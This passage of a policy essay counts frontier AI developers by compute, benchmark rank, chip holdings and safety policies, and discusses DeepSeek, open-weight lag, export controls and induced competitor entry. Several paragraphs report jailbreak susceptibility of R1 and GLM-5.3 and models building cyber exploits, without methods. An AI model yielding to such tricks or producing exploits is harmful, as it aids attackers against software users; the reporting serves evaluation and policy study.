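A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 46 times the threshold compute. Only five of the twelve developers had a model that Epoch estimated to be within a factor of ten of Grok-3: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose model was still in training. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the leading model's compute therefore cuts the mid-2025 count from twelve to five.

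Forecasts show the same split. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. But its median forecast is for only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a narrower set of notable models and gives a historical median of just three a year within that range. The number of developers is smaller still, because one developer can release several models.

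### Developers near the top of the rankings

Computing power is only an indirect sign of ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring 51 or more in early June 2026. By 17 July, six labs did: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), China's Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (both 51). For most of the time since late 2022, one or two labs had been at the top.

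Under a stricter rule that counts only labs within five points of the leader, the July count is three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. Google was more than five points behind. In early September, its best model ranked tenth, behind a new Meta model, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Four weeks later, Google drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On 28 October, it took first place with a model available only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 18 November, it was third again, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

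The count also depends on the tests. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, though unchanged, went from 3 points behind the leader on the old version to 12 points behind on the new one, so the five-point rule would include Moonshot on the old version but not on the new. Under the new index, the rule counts two labs on the day it appeared and three the next day, when Google's new model arrived. The leading lab also varied by test, with Anthropic's models first on four of the nine, OpenAI's on two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's on one each.

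Ordinary users see much less difference between developers. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts six companies in the top tier in March 2026, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other and Alibaba and DeepSeek further back. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta was fourth and Anthropic was seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd but only 39 points behind Google's top model, so voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Votes reflect taste as well as ability, and most people don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models from the rest.

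### Developers with the most computing power

Another way to count frontier developers is by the computing power each one uses, since running many experiments takes far more chips than training one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
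| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The first three used about 74 per cent of the five developers' combined total. If a developer needs a million chips to count as being at the frontier, three qualify and Meta falls short by 4,000, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. If it needs half as many as the largest user, Meta also qualifies, making four.

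Epoch's researchers used financial filings, analysts' estimates, the companies' statements about electrical power and their own study of data centres. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between AI research and other uses. The estimates leave out Chinese developers, Microsoft and Amazon, so they can't show what share of the world's AI computing power the leaders use.

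They are also a year old, and the industry is moving fast. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

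OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, and SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. A developer that falls behind can therefore still supply chips to those ahead of it.

### Developers with a published safety policy

The last rule counts companies that have published a policy for dealing with severe risks from their most advanced models. The first such policy dates to September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

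The number of developers that had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025 was also twelve, but only six companies are on both lists. The policy list omits Mistral and every Chinese company, but includes Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42, none of which is near the top of the capability rankings. The policies also differ a good deal, and only eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. The policy list shows which companies have accepted a certain kind of public commitment, but it would be a poor guide to which can build a dangerous model. In future, being on the list will also be weaker evidence of a company's caution, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

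### The counts side by side

In this table, "~" marks an estimate and "–" means that no reasonable count exists.

| Rule | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is building general AI | – | ~70 | ~72 | – | – | – | – |
| Has trained a model with over 10^25 operations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ~3 | ~12 | ~15–20 |
| Is near the top in capability | – | ~1 | ~3 | ~5 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 |
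| Uses at least half as much computing power as the largest user | – | – | – | – | – | ~4 | – |
| Has published a frontier safety policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ~2 | 12 | 12 or more |

The figures in the first row cover the periods 2015–2017 and 2018–2020. The only sources for 2010, the year DeepMind began, are technical surveys of selected projects.

In the second row, the three developers for 2023 are OpenAI, Google and Inflection. The range for late 2026 assumes that several of Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent have since passed the threshold. This is likely, given how well their newest models perform, but not certain.

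The capability row is least well supported before 2023, because there was no common ranking. The count for 2015 includes only DeepMind, and the count for 2018 adds OpenAI and Google's other AI group. The five developers for 2021 are those that built the large language models described earlier, with Microsoft and Nvidia counted as one team. The count for 2025 is based on the January 2026 index, on which OpenAI scored 50, Anthropic 49 and Google 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

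The number of developers able to train a large model has risen steeply, but the number near the top hasn't grown steadily. It probably fell between 2021 and 2023, when GPT-4 put OpenAI well ahead, then recovered to three. The field has therefore become crowded since Anthropic's founding only if we count every developer able to train a large model.

### A crowded field or a group of three

It has become easier to argue that the field is crowded. At least fifteen companies had recent language models of their own in autumn 2026. Seven were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines), six were Chinese (Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Ant Group), and the other two were Mistral in France and Upstage in South Korea. A lower threshold would surely put the total in the dozens. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been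 trained with more than 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-3.

Some of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's Large 4, released in October, as the most capable model from outside the United States and China. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo. In Amazon's own test of programming tasks from its business, Ergo passed 65 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 59 per cent. Both beat the previous generation from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 (55 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.8 (41 per cent). Amazon has an interest in the result, but Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also finds that the gap is short. He estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo 177.

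The same releases can support the opposite reading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent of Amazon's programming test. On a set of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 68 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 36 and Ergo 21. The followers are close on everyday programming but far behind on the research tasks that would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development. There is a similar gap in revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

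The leading group isn't always the same three companies; Google, for example, wasn't in it in the summer of 2026. Its return wasn't very surprising, because at the end of 2025 it had more computing power than any other company except perhaps OpenAI. A company with Google's chips can recover from a bad year, but Moonshot would find it much harder to stay in the top three than to reach it once.

If only a few labs set the pace, stopping all of them might delay AI much more than one would expect from the short gaps between models. In one online debate, a participant argued that nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind was pursuing general AI nearly as effectively, and that timelines might lengthen by five to ten years if those three stopped. The participant's main example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Many researchers had experimented with the idea, but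 nobody else put serious resources into it until OpenAI showed that it worked. Another participant added that breakthroughs often come from a few people whose approach was unpopular until it succeeded.

Followers can copy ideas, and even outputs, from the labs ahead of them, so their speed while following is weak evidence of how fast they would move alone. The usual argument that stopping the leaders would gain only months, because followers are only months behind, therefore doesn't hold.

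How long stopping the leaders would delay a dangerous capability depends on how fast the followers could progress alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders would reach the capability in 24 months and the followers are 3 months behind, so they have 27 months of work left at the leaders' pace. If the followers could keep up 90 per cent of that pace alone, they would get there in 30 months, a delay of six months. At half the pace, the delay would be two and a half years. For a delay of five to ten years, the followers would have to slow to between a third and a fifth of the leaders' pace.

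That much of a slowdown looks unlikely in late 2026. The participant dismissed Meta as being at a dead end, but Meta has since overtaken Google for a while, and Moonshot has led at least one difficult test. If the three leaders' chips passed to their rivals, the delay would be even shorter. A delay of one or two years is more plausible, but only if all three leaders stopped together and their chips went unused.

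### Which count to use

For the misuse of available models, the relevant counts are the larger ones, which include every developer that has passed a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous after a better one appears. The number of such developers hardly ever falls, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Epoch finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyberattack skills, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A lab that withholds such a skill can therefore expect to delay its spread by about half a year. Even for misuse, the count is an imperfect measure of risk, because one poorly guarded model matters more than ten well-guarded ones.

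When measuring the speed of progress, the count should include only labs whose discoveries the others build on or whose research budgets are comparable to the largest. Roughly three to five labs meet that standard in 2026. Epoch's figures overstate the computing power available for research, because OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers.

The number of labs with a real chance of reaching a dangerous capability first may fall as the leader gets closer to it, even if no lab leaves the field. A lab three months behind has a fair chance of overtaking a leader that is two years away from the capability, but almost none if the leader is a month away. Public rankings can't show how many contenders remain because they leave out models that labs keep private.

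A lab may therefore have many substitutes for one purpose and few for another. If its chatbot helps someone commit fraud, it can point to a dozen others that would have done nearly as well. But when critics accuse it of speeding up the race to superintelligence, it can point to perhaps two to four comparable rivals, and in some months only one. The crowded field is a much better excuse for harms like fraud than for speeding up the race, which is the harm that worried the labs' founders.

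## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases changed for American labs

If one American lab closes, its nearest replacement is usually another American lab. DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, made it much harder to assume that nobody would replace the American labs if they all stopped. It released its V3 language model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both were free to download. R1 drew a great deal of public attention, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

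### What V3 and R1 could do

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it cheaper to train and run. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time. Amodei agreed that V3 came close on some important tasks, but thought Claude remained much better at others, such as real-world programming.

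R1 can also reason at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown with o1, which it previewed in September 2024, that this greatly improves a model's results in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek achieved something similar. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked which were correct. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, this way, without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek gave the final R1 further training, including on examples of clear reasoning.

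| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces), percentile among human competitors | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified), % solved | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond), % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and programming but well behind on factual knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble using o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. But users also rated R1 highly, and by 24 January it shared first place on the Arena website with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for writing style. A January analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth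 of the cost.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, which many people compared with the billions that American companies were spending. The figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. About 96 per cent of it covers the main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, according to the technical report. The additional training for R1 cost $294,000, calculated in the same way.

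The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts a similar number, about 2.5 million. The same formulas give a training computation of 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the 10^25 threshold, so counts based on that threshold missed DeepSeek.

The $6 million figure is a poor guide to what it costs to become a competitor. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, cited reports that the company had about 50,000 chips of that generation, worth roughly $1 billion. If those reports were right, training V3 used about 4 per cent of them. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and said that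 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was still cheaper to train, but a company with $6 million and no prior research could not have made it.

### Why a free download stays in every later baseline

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Z.ai acknowledges this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework calls open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. It adds that the developer can no longer see how people use the model after releasing it, and that fixes help only if users install them.

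Every baseline after January 2025 therefore includes R1. An American lab that refused in 2026 to release a model no more capable than R1 would have prevented almost nothing. This would still be true if DeepSeek went bankrupt or the Chinese government banned its work, because open releases set a minimum level of freely available ability that can rise but can't fall.

Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But this obstacle doesn't last long. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

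DeepSeek's safeguards are weaker too. Guo and colleagues conceded that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later version, R1-0528, with a common method of bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

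This helps an American lab argue that it is more careful than the lab that would replace it, but only when the replacement is the maker of a model like R1 and not another American lab.

### A Chinese substitute or a point on the cost curve

Some responded to DeepSeek by arguing that China could now fill any gap American labs left. A lab could no longer assume that a pause by every American company would stop AI development. Treasury Secretary Bessent relied on the same idea when he ruled out an American pause.

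Amodei took Chinese competition seriously but thought people had misunderstood the releases. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost a quarter to a third as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was also somewhat worse, which he generously counted as another factor of two, so about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. If Sonnet had cost $40 million, V3 would have cost about $5 million on this trend. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He thought it was new and important that a Chinese company had reached that point first.

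The history of open-weight models supports him. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024, while R1 was 130 days behind. Free models close to the frontier therefore already existed before R1, but an American company had made the closest one, and the US government could have regulated it.

Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for American controls on chip exports to China. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He believed that without those chips, China would lack such AI, at least for a time.

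Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success didn't mean the export controls had failed, since they were never meant to keep tens of thousands of chips out of China. He said smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of chips, some of which were probably shipped while they were still legal to export. Amodei saw this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since the company would otherwise have bought only the best chips.

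The two views have different implications for a lab's defence. A lab can only respond to Chinese progress if that progress is fixed, but if chip controls can slow it, the baseline depends partly on government policy, which labs try to influence. A longer American lead would also make it safer for American labs to slow down together, so a lab that cites China as its reason for not pausing should want that lead for more than commercial reasons. Anthropic has an interest in weaker Chinese competitors, though Amodei denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition.

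### How far behind the followers are

The follower gap is the time a developer needs to match a capability the leader already has. In January 2025, Amodei described DeepSeek's V3 as close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. This was one competitor's judgement of one model, and later estimates use more systematic methods.

Raschka counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with a given score on Artificial Analysis' long-run index to the release of an open-weight model with the same score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. The gap then grows daily until the next open release.

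Epoch AI measures how far the best open-weight models lag using its own index, which combines results from many tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it estimated the average since January at four months, a difference in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it in a July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also had models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as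 far in the attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even at release. However, a run of the attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5.

CAISI reached a compatible conclusion about GLM-5.2. It judged the model to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

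Barry produced Epoch's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by comparing its score on Epoch's cyber index with the record of closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, appear to count the months back from October, when Epoch published the result. Z.ai released the model in August, so it may have been only four or five months behind at release.

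| Period | Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek V3, overall judgement | 7–10 months |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek R1, general index | 130 days at release |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months on average |
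| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the tests and starting dates differ. AISI's cyber gap and Raschka's general gap both narrowed, while Epoch's general gap grew slightly. The safest conclusion is that open-weight models have stayed two to ten months behind since DeepSeek's releases, with a longer gap for hacking than for general ability. Amodei's figure for the American lead over China in November 2026, rarely more than six to twelve months, is slightly longer than most test results suggest.

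He may have good reason, because Moonshot's releases are probably more than 64 days behind Anthropic's internal models. AISI may instead have overestimated the gap, because its researchers didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models. Open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to what Chinese companies can build, because those companies may keep their best models private.

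A lag of a few months can be a large gap when abilities are growing quickly. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that put open models about 5.7 months behind in offensive cyber skills. It also found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could.

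### Whether chip controls widened the gap

Amodei expected the gap in chips between American companies and DeepSeek to grow greatly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November 2026, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

He predicted what would follow less accurately. In January 2025 he thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap. He wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more. Almost two years later, Chinese companies with far fewer chips were still releasing reasoning models a few months behind the best.

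*2028*, Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026, attributes this to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" but estimates the American lead at "at least several months". It thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

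These claims are consistent if Chinese labs would have caught up without the controls, as Anthropic believes. Anthropic points out that executives at those labs name the chip shortage as one of their main constraints. This is decent evidence, because the executives have little reason to make American policy look effective. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and one would also expect a lead of a few months if the controls had made little difference.

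### What a seven-month gap buys

Suppose a leading lab has built a model with a new hacking ability and is deciding whether to release it. The nearest American rival is three months behind, and open-weight developers are seven. If the lab releases the model, its customers get the ability immediately, with safeguards, and anyone can download a similar model seven months later.

If the open-weight developers work entirely on their own, holding a model back doesn't change when the free download arrives in month 7. If only one lab holds back, customers wait until month 3, when the rival releases its version. If every leading lab holds back, nobody gets the ability until month 7, and it then arrives with few safeguards. Abstaining could therefore delay the first release by at most seven months.

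Abstaining achieves more if followers learn from leaders' research, from their models' outputs or just from seeing that something is possible. Suppose the followers have seven months of work to do, but work at half speed until somebody releases the ability. If all the leading labs hold back, the followers take 14 months. If only one lab holds back and its rival releases a model after three months, the followers have done a month and a half of work by then and do the rest at full speed. They finish after 8.5 months, so the lab has delayed the free download by about six weeks.

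| Who holds back | Followers work at full speed alone | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| One lab | Month 7 | Month 8.5 | Month 9.25 |
| All leading labs | Month 7 | Month 14 | Month 28 |

The speeds are invented, but the limit on how long one lab can delay the free download doesn't depend on them. Even if followers made no progress without a leader to learn from, one lab's restraint would delay the download by only three months, because its rival would release the ability by then. That limit doesn't apply if the labs jointly decide to hold back.

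The example also assumes that the lab keeps its model secret. If the lab announces the model but restricts access to it, competitors still learn that the ability is achievable, and Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 suggests that this knowledge alone can save them months.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations that wanted to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. About four months after Mythos was announced, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which the researchers say has strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple tricks defeated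 GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

Anthropic was assessing a competitor's product when it found GLM-5.3 dangerous, but Epoch's researchers found the same. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

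Nobody knows whether Anthropic's restraint delayed GLM-5.3. It may not have. AISI saw one of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos, so Chinese developers may have had another leader to learn from. The restraint was still useful because it gave defenders time to repair thousands of flaws, and a delay of a few months is worth much more when somebody has a plan for using it.

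### Catching up and getting there first

A short gap between a leader and its followers is weak evidence that the followers could have reached a new ability without the leader. R1 is a good example. Amodei wrote that it "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1. The 130 days in Raschka's measurement is also about the time between o1's preview and R1's release. By then, DeepSeek knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the money.

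DeepSeek also made advances of its own. With R1-Zero, it showed that a model could learn to reason without human examples, and it published the method. Its report on V3 describes the first successful use, at that scale, of a training technique that saves computing power by storing numbers less precisely. Amodei called V3's engineering innovations genuine and impressive, and expected American labs to adopt any they hadn't already discovered.

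These achievements made known abilities cheaper, which is some, though not strong, evidence that DeepSeek could reach new ones. Finding a new method usually takes many failed experiments, and each uses computing power. If Anthropic is right that more chips lead to more discoveries, China's chip shortage should hinder it more in reaching new abilities first than in catching up.

An American lab can say with some confidence that if it releases a new ability, a Chinese company will probably offer something similar within a year. It has much less evidence that China would reach the same ability at nearly the same time if every American lab stopped. The worry that a rival state would fill the gap depends on this second claim.

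The distinction may matter less as AI takes over more of the research. A follower that copies a model good at AI research could use it to look for the next advance, and would then depend less on a leader.

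## Whether safety-motivated labs drew in the competitors who now excuse them

A lab that uses its rivals as an excuse may have helped create them. Induced entry is the arrival of a competitor that, without the lab, would have come later or not at all. Such competitors can't excuse the lab's founding, because the founding-date baseline has to exclude them. If a rival would have come later anyway, the baseline includes it only from that later date.

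The correction can be large. In the simple model of identical developers, the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points of risk if the other two would have existed anyway. If one of them entered the field only because of the third, the third's founding adds 17.28 points. If both did, it adds all 89.28 points.

The correction can also turn a safer lab's founding from a good decision into a bad one. Leaving race pressure aside, the safer newcomer with three rivals lowers the risk by 4.4 points if all three would have entered anyway. If one of them entered only because of the newcomer, the reduction is 1.5 points. If two did, founding the lab raises the risk by 12.9 points.

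### Labs founded against other labs

OpenAI is the clearest case. Altman proposed it in 2015 so that somebody other than Google would build AI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' later messages. In November 2015, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Three months later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped".

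Without DeepMind, OpenAI would probably not have started in 2015, or not with that urgency. Its researchers would still have worked on AI, though, so at first OpenAI mostly moved talent between labs. In February 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman listed competing offers to its researchers. Facebook's lab had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and DeepMind had offered a different researcher $250,000.

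It also made that talent more expensive. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding salary by $100,000. Less than three weeks earlier, Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a "neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company winning.

Some of OpenAI's founders would not have considered a larger field harmful. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer for a magazine that many AI agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". A month later, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep one company from controlling AI. On that view, drawing in competitors was part of the plan. Most race models conflict with this view, but it means that the founders and their critics disagree about whether a larger field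 is harmful as well as about the history.

Anthropic's founders broke away from OpenAI much as OpenAI's founders had set themselves against Google. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that they distrusted Altman's leadership and wanted more control over how AI developed. One of those who left told her that they were "on a clock", because rising training costs would soon make it too expensive to start a competitor. It is hard to imagine Anthropic without OpenAI, where its founders gained their experience, their reputation and their reason to leave.

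xAI is less certain. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023, after years of falling out with Altman. But he was already afraid of DeepMind in 2015 and had plenty of money, so he might have started an AI company even if OpenAI had never existed.

People worried about AI risk also helped fund the first three labs. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime supporter of AI safety research, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. One critic thinks this money kept OpenAI running and reassured sceptical safety researchers. Other investors might have supplied the money, but they probably would not have reassured those researchers.

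### Staff who left to start rivals

Labs also train people who later compete with them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start Inflection in 2022, and a former DeepMind researcher co-founded Mistral. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman of Thinking Machines was on OpenAI's founding staff.

Big companies without a safety mission have lost people in the same way. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere after working at Google on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. If DeepMind had never existed, Google Brain would presumably have trained some of the same people, and some of them would have left to start companies.

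DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned to China from overseas. Most were new graduates, doctoral students or people a few years out of university. Departing staff therefore account for several American competitors and one French one, but not for DeepSeek, the Chinese company that did most to change the argument about replacement.

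### Demonstrations that redirected money

A successful product shows investors where to put their money. Hao's account of the response to GPT-3 in 2020 suggests that research results alone did this only weakly. DeepMind gave more resources to language models. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, wanted to pool the company's computers to train one giant model, but its leaders didn't act on the idea. Facebook researchers asked for similar resources and didn't get them. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their existing research without stopping anything else.

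ChatGPT changed this in November 2022. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Meta put its full resources into catching up, and Chinese investors began to fund very large models. Hao concludes that before then, nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, had been willing to spend without limit on scaling. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without saying exactly what it would be good for.

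Liang's account supports part of this. 于 (2023) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, just after his hedge fund had named its new AI company DeepSeek. He said GPT-3 had made clear that progress would need a lot of computing power, and that he began hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular.

But Liang was interested in AI long before that. High-Flyer had 100 graphics chips in 2015, about 1,000 in 2019 and, after investing 1 billion yuan in 2021, about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. He said a purely financial business would have needed only a few, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. He also said the real shock for insiders had been AlexNet, an image-recognition system that researchers in Toronto built in 2012.

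ChatGPT probably determined when Liang started a language-model company, but not whether he would ever start one. GPT-3 may have influenced him more than the dates suggest, because he bought most of the chips after seeing it. He also had a reason to stress curiosity over imitation in his interview, since he was recruiting at the time. Even so, he had the chips more than a year before the boom.

OpenAI's o1 gave DeepSeek a new direction in 2024 but did not bring it into the field, since the company already existed.

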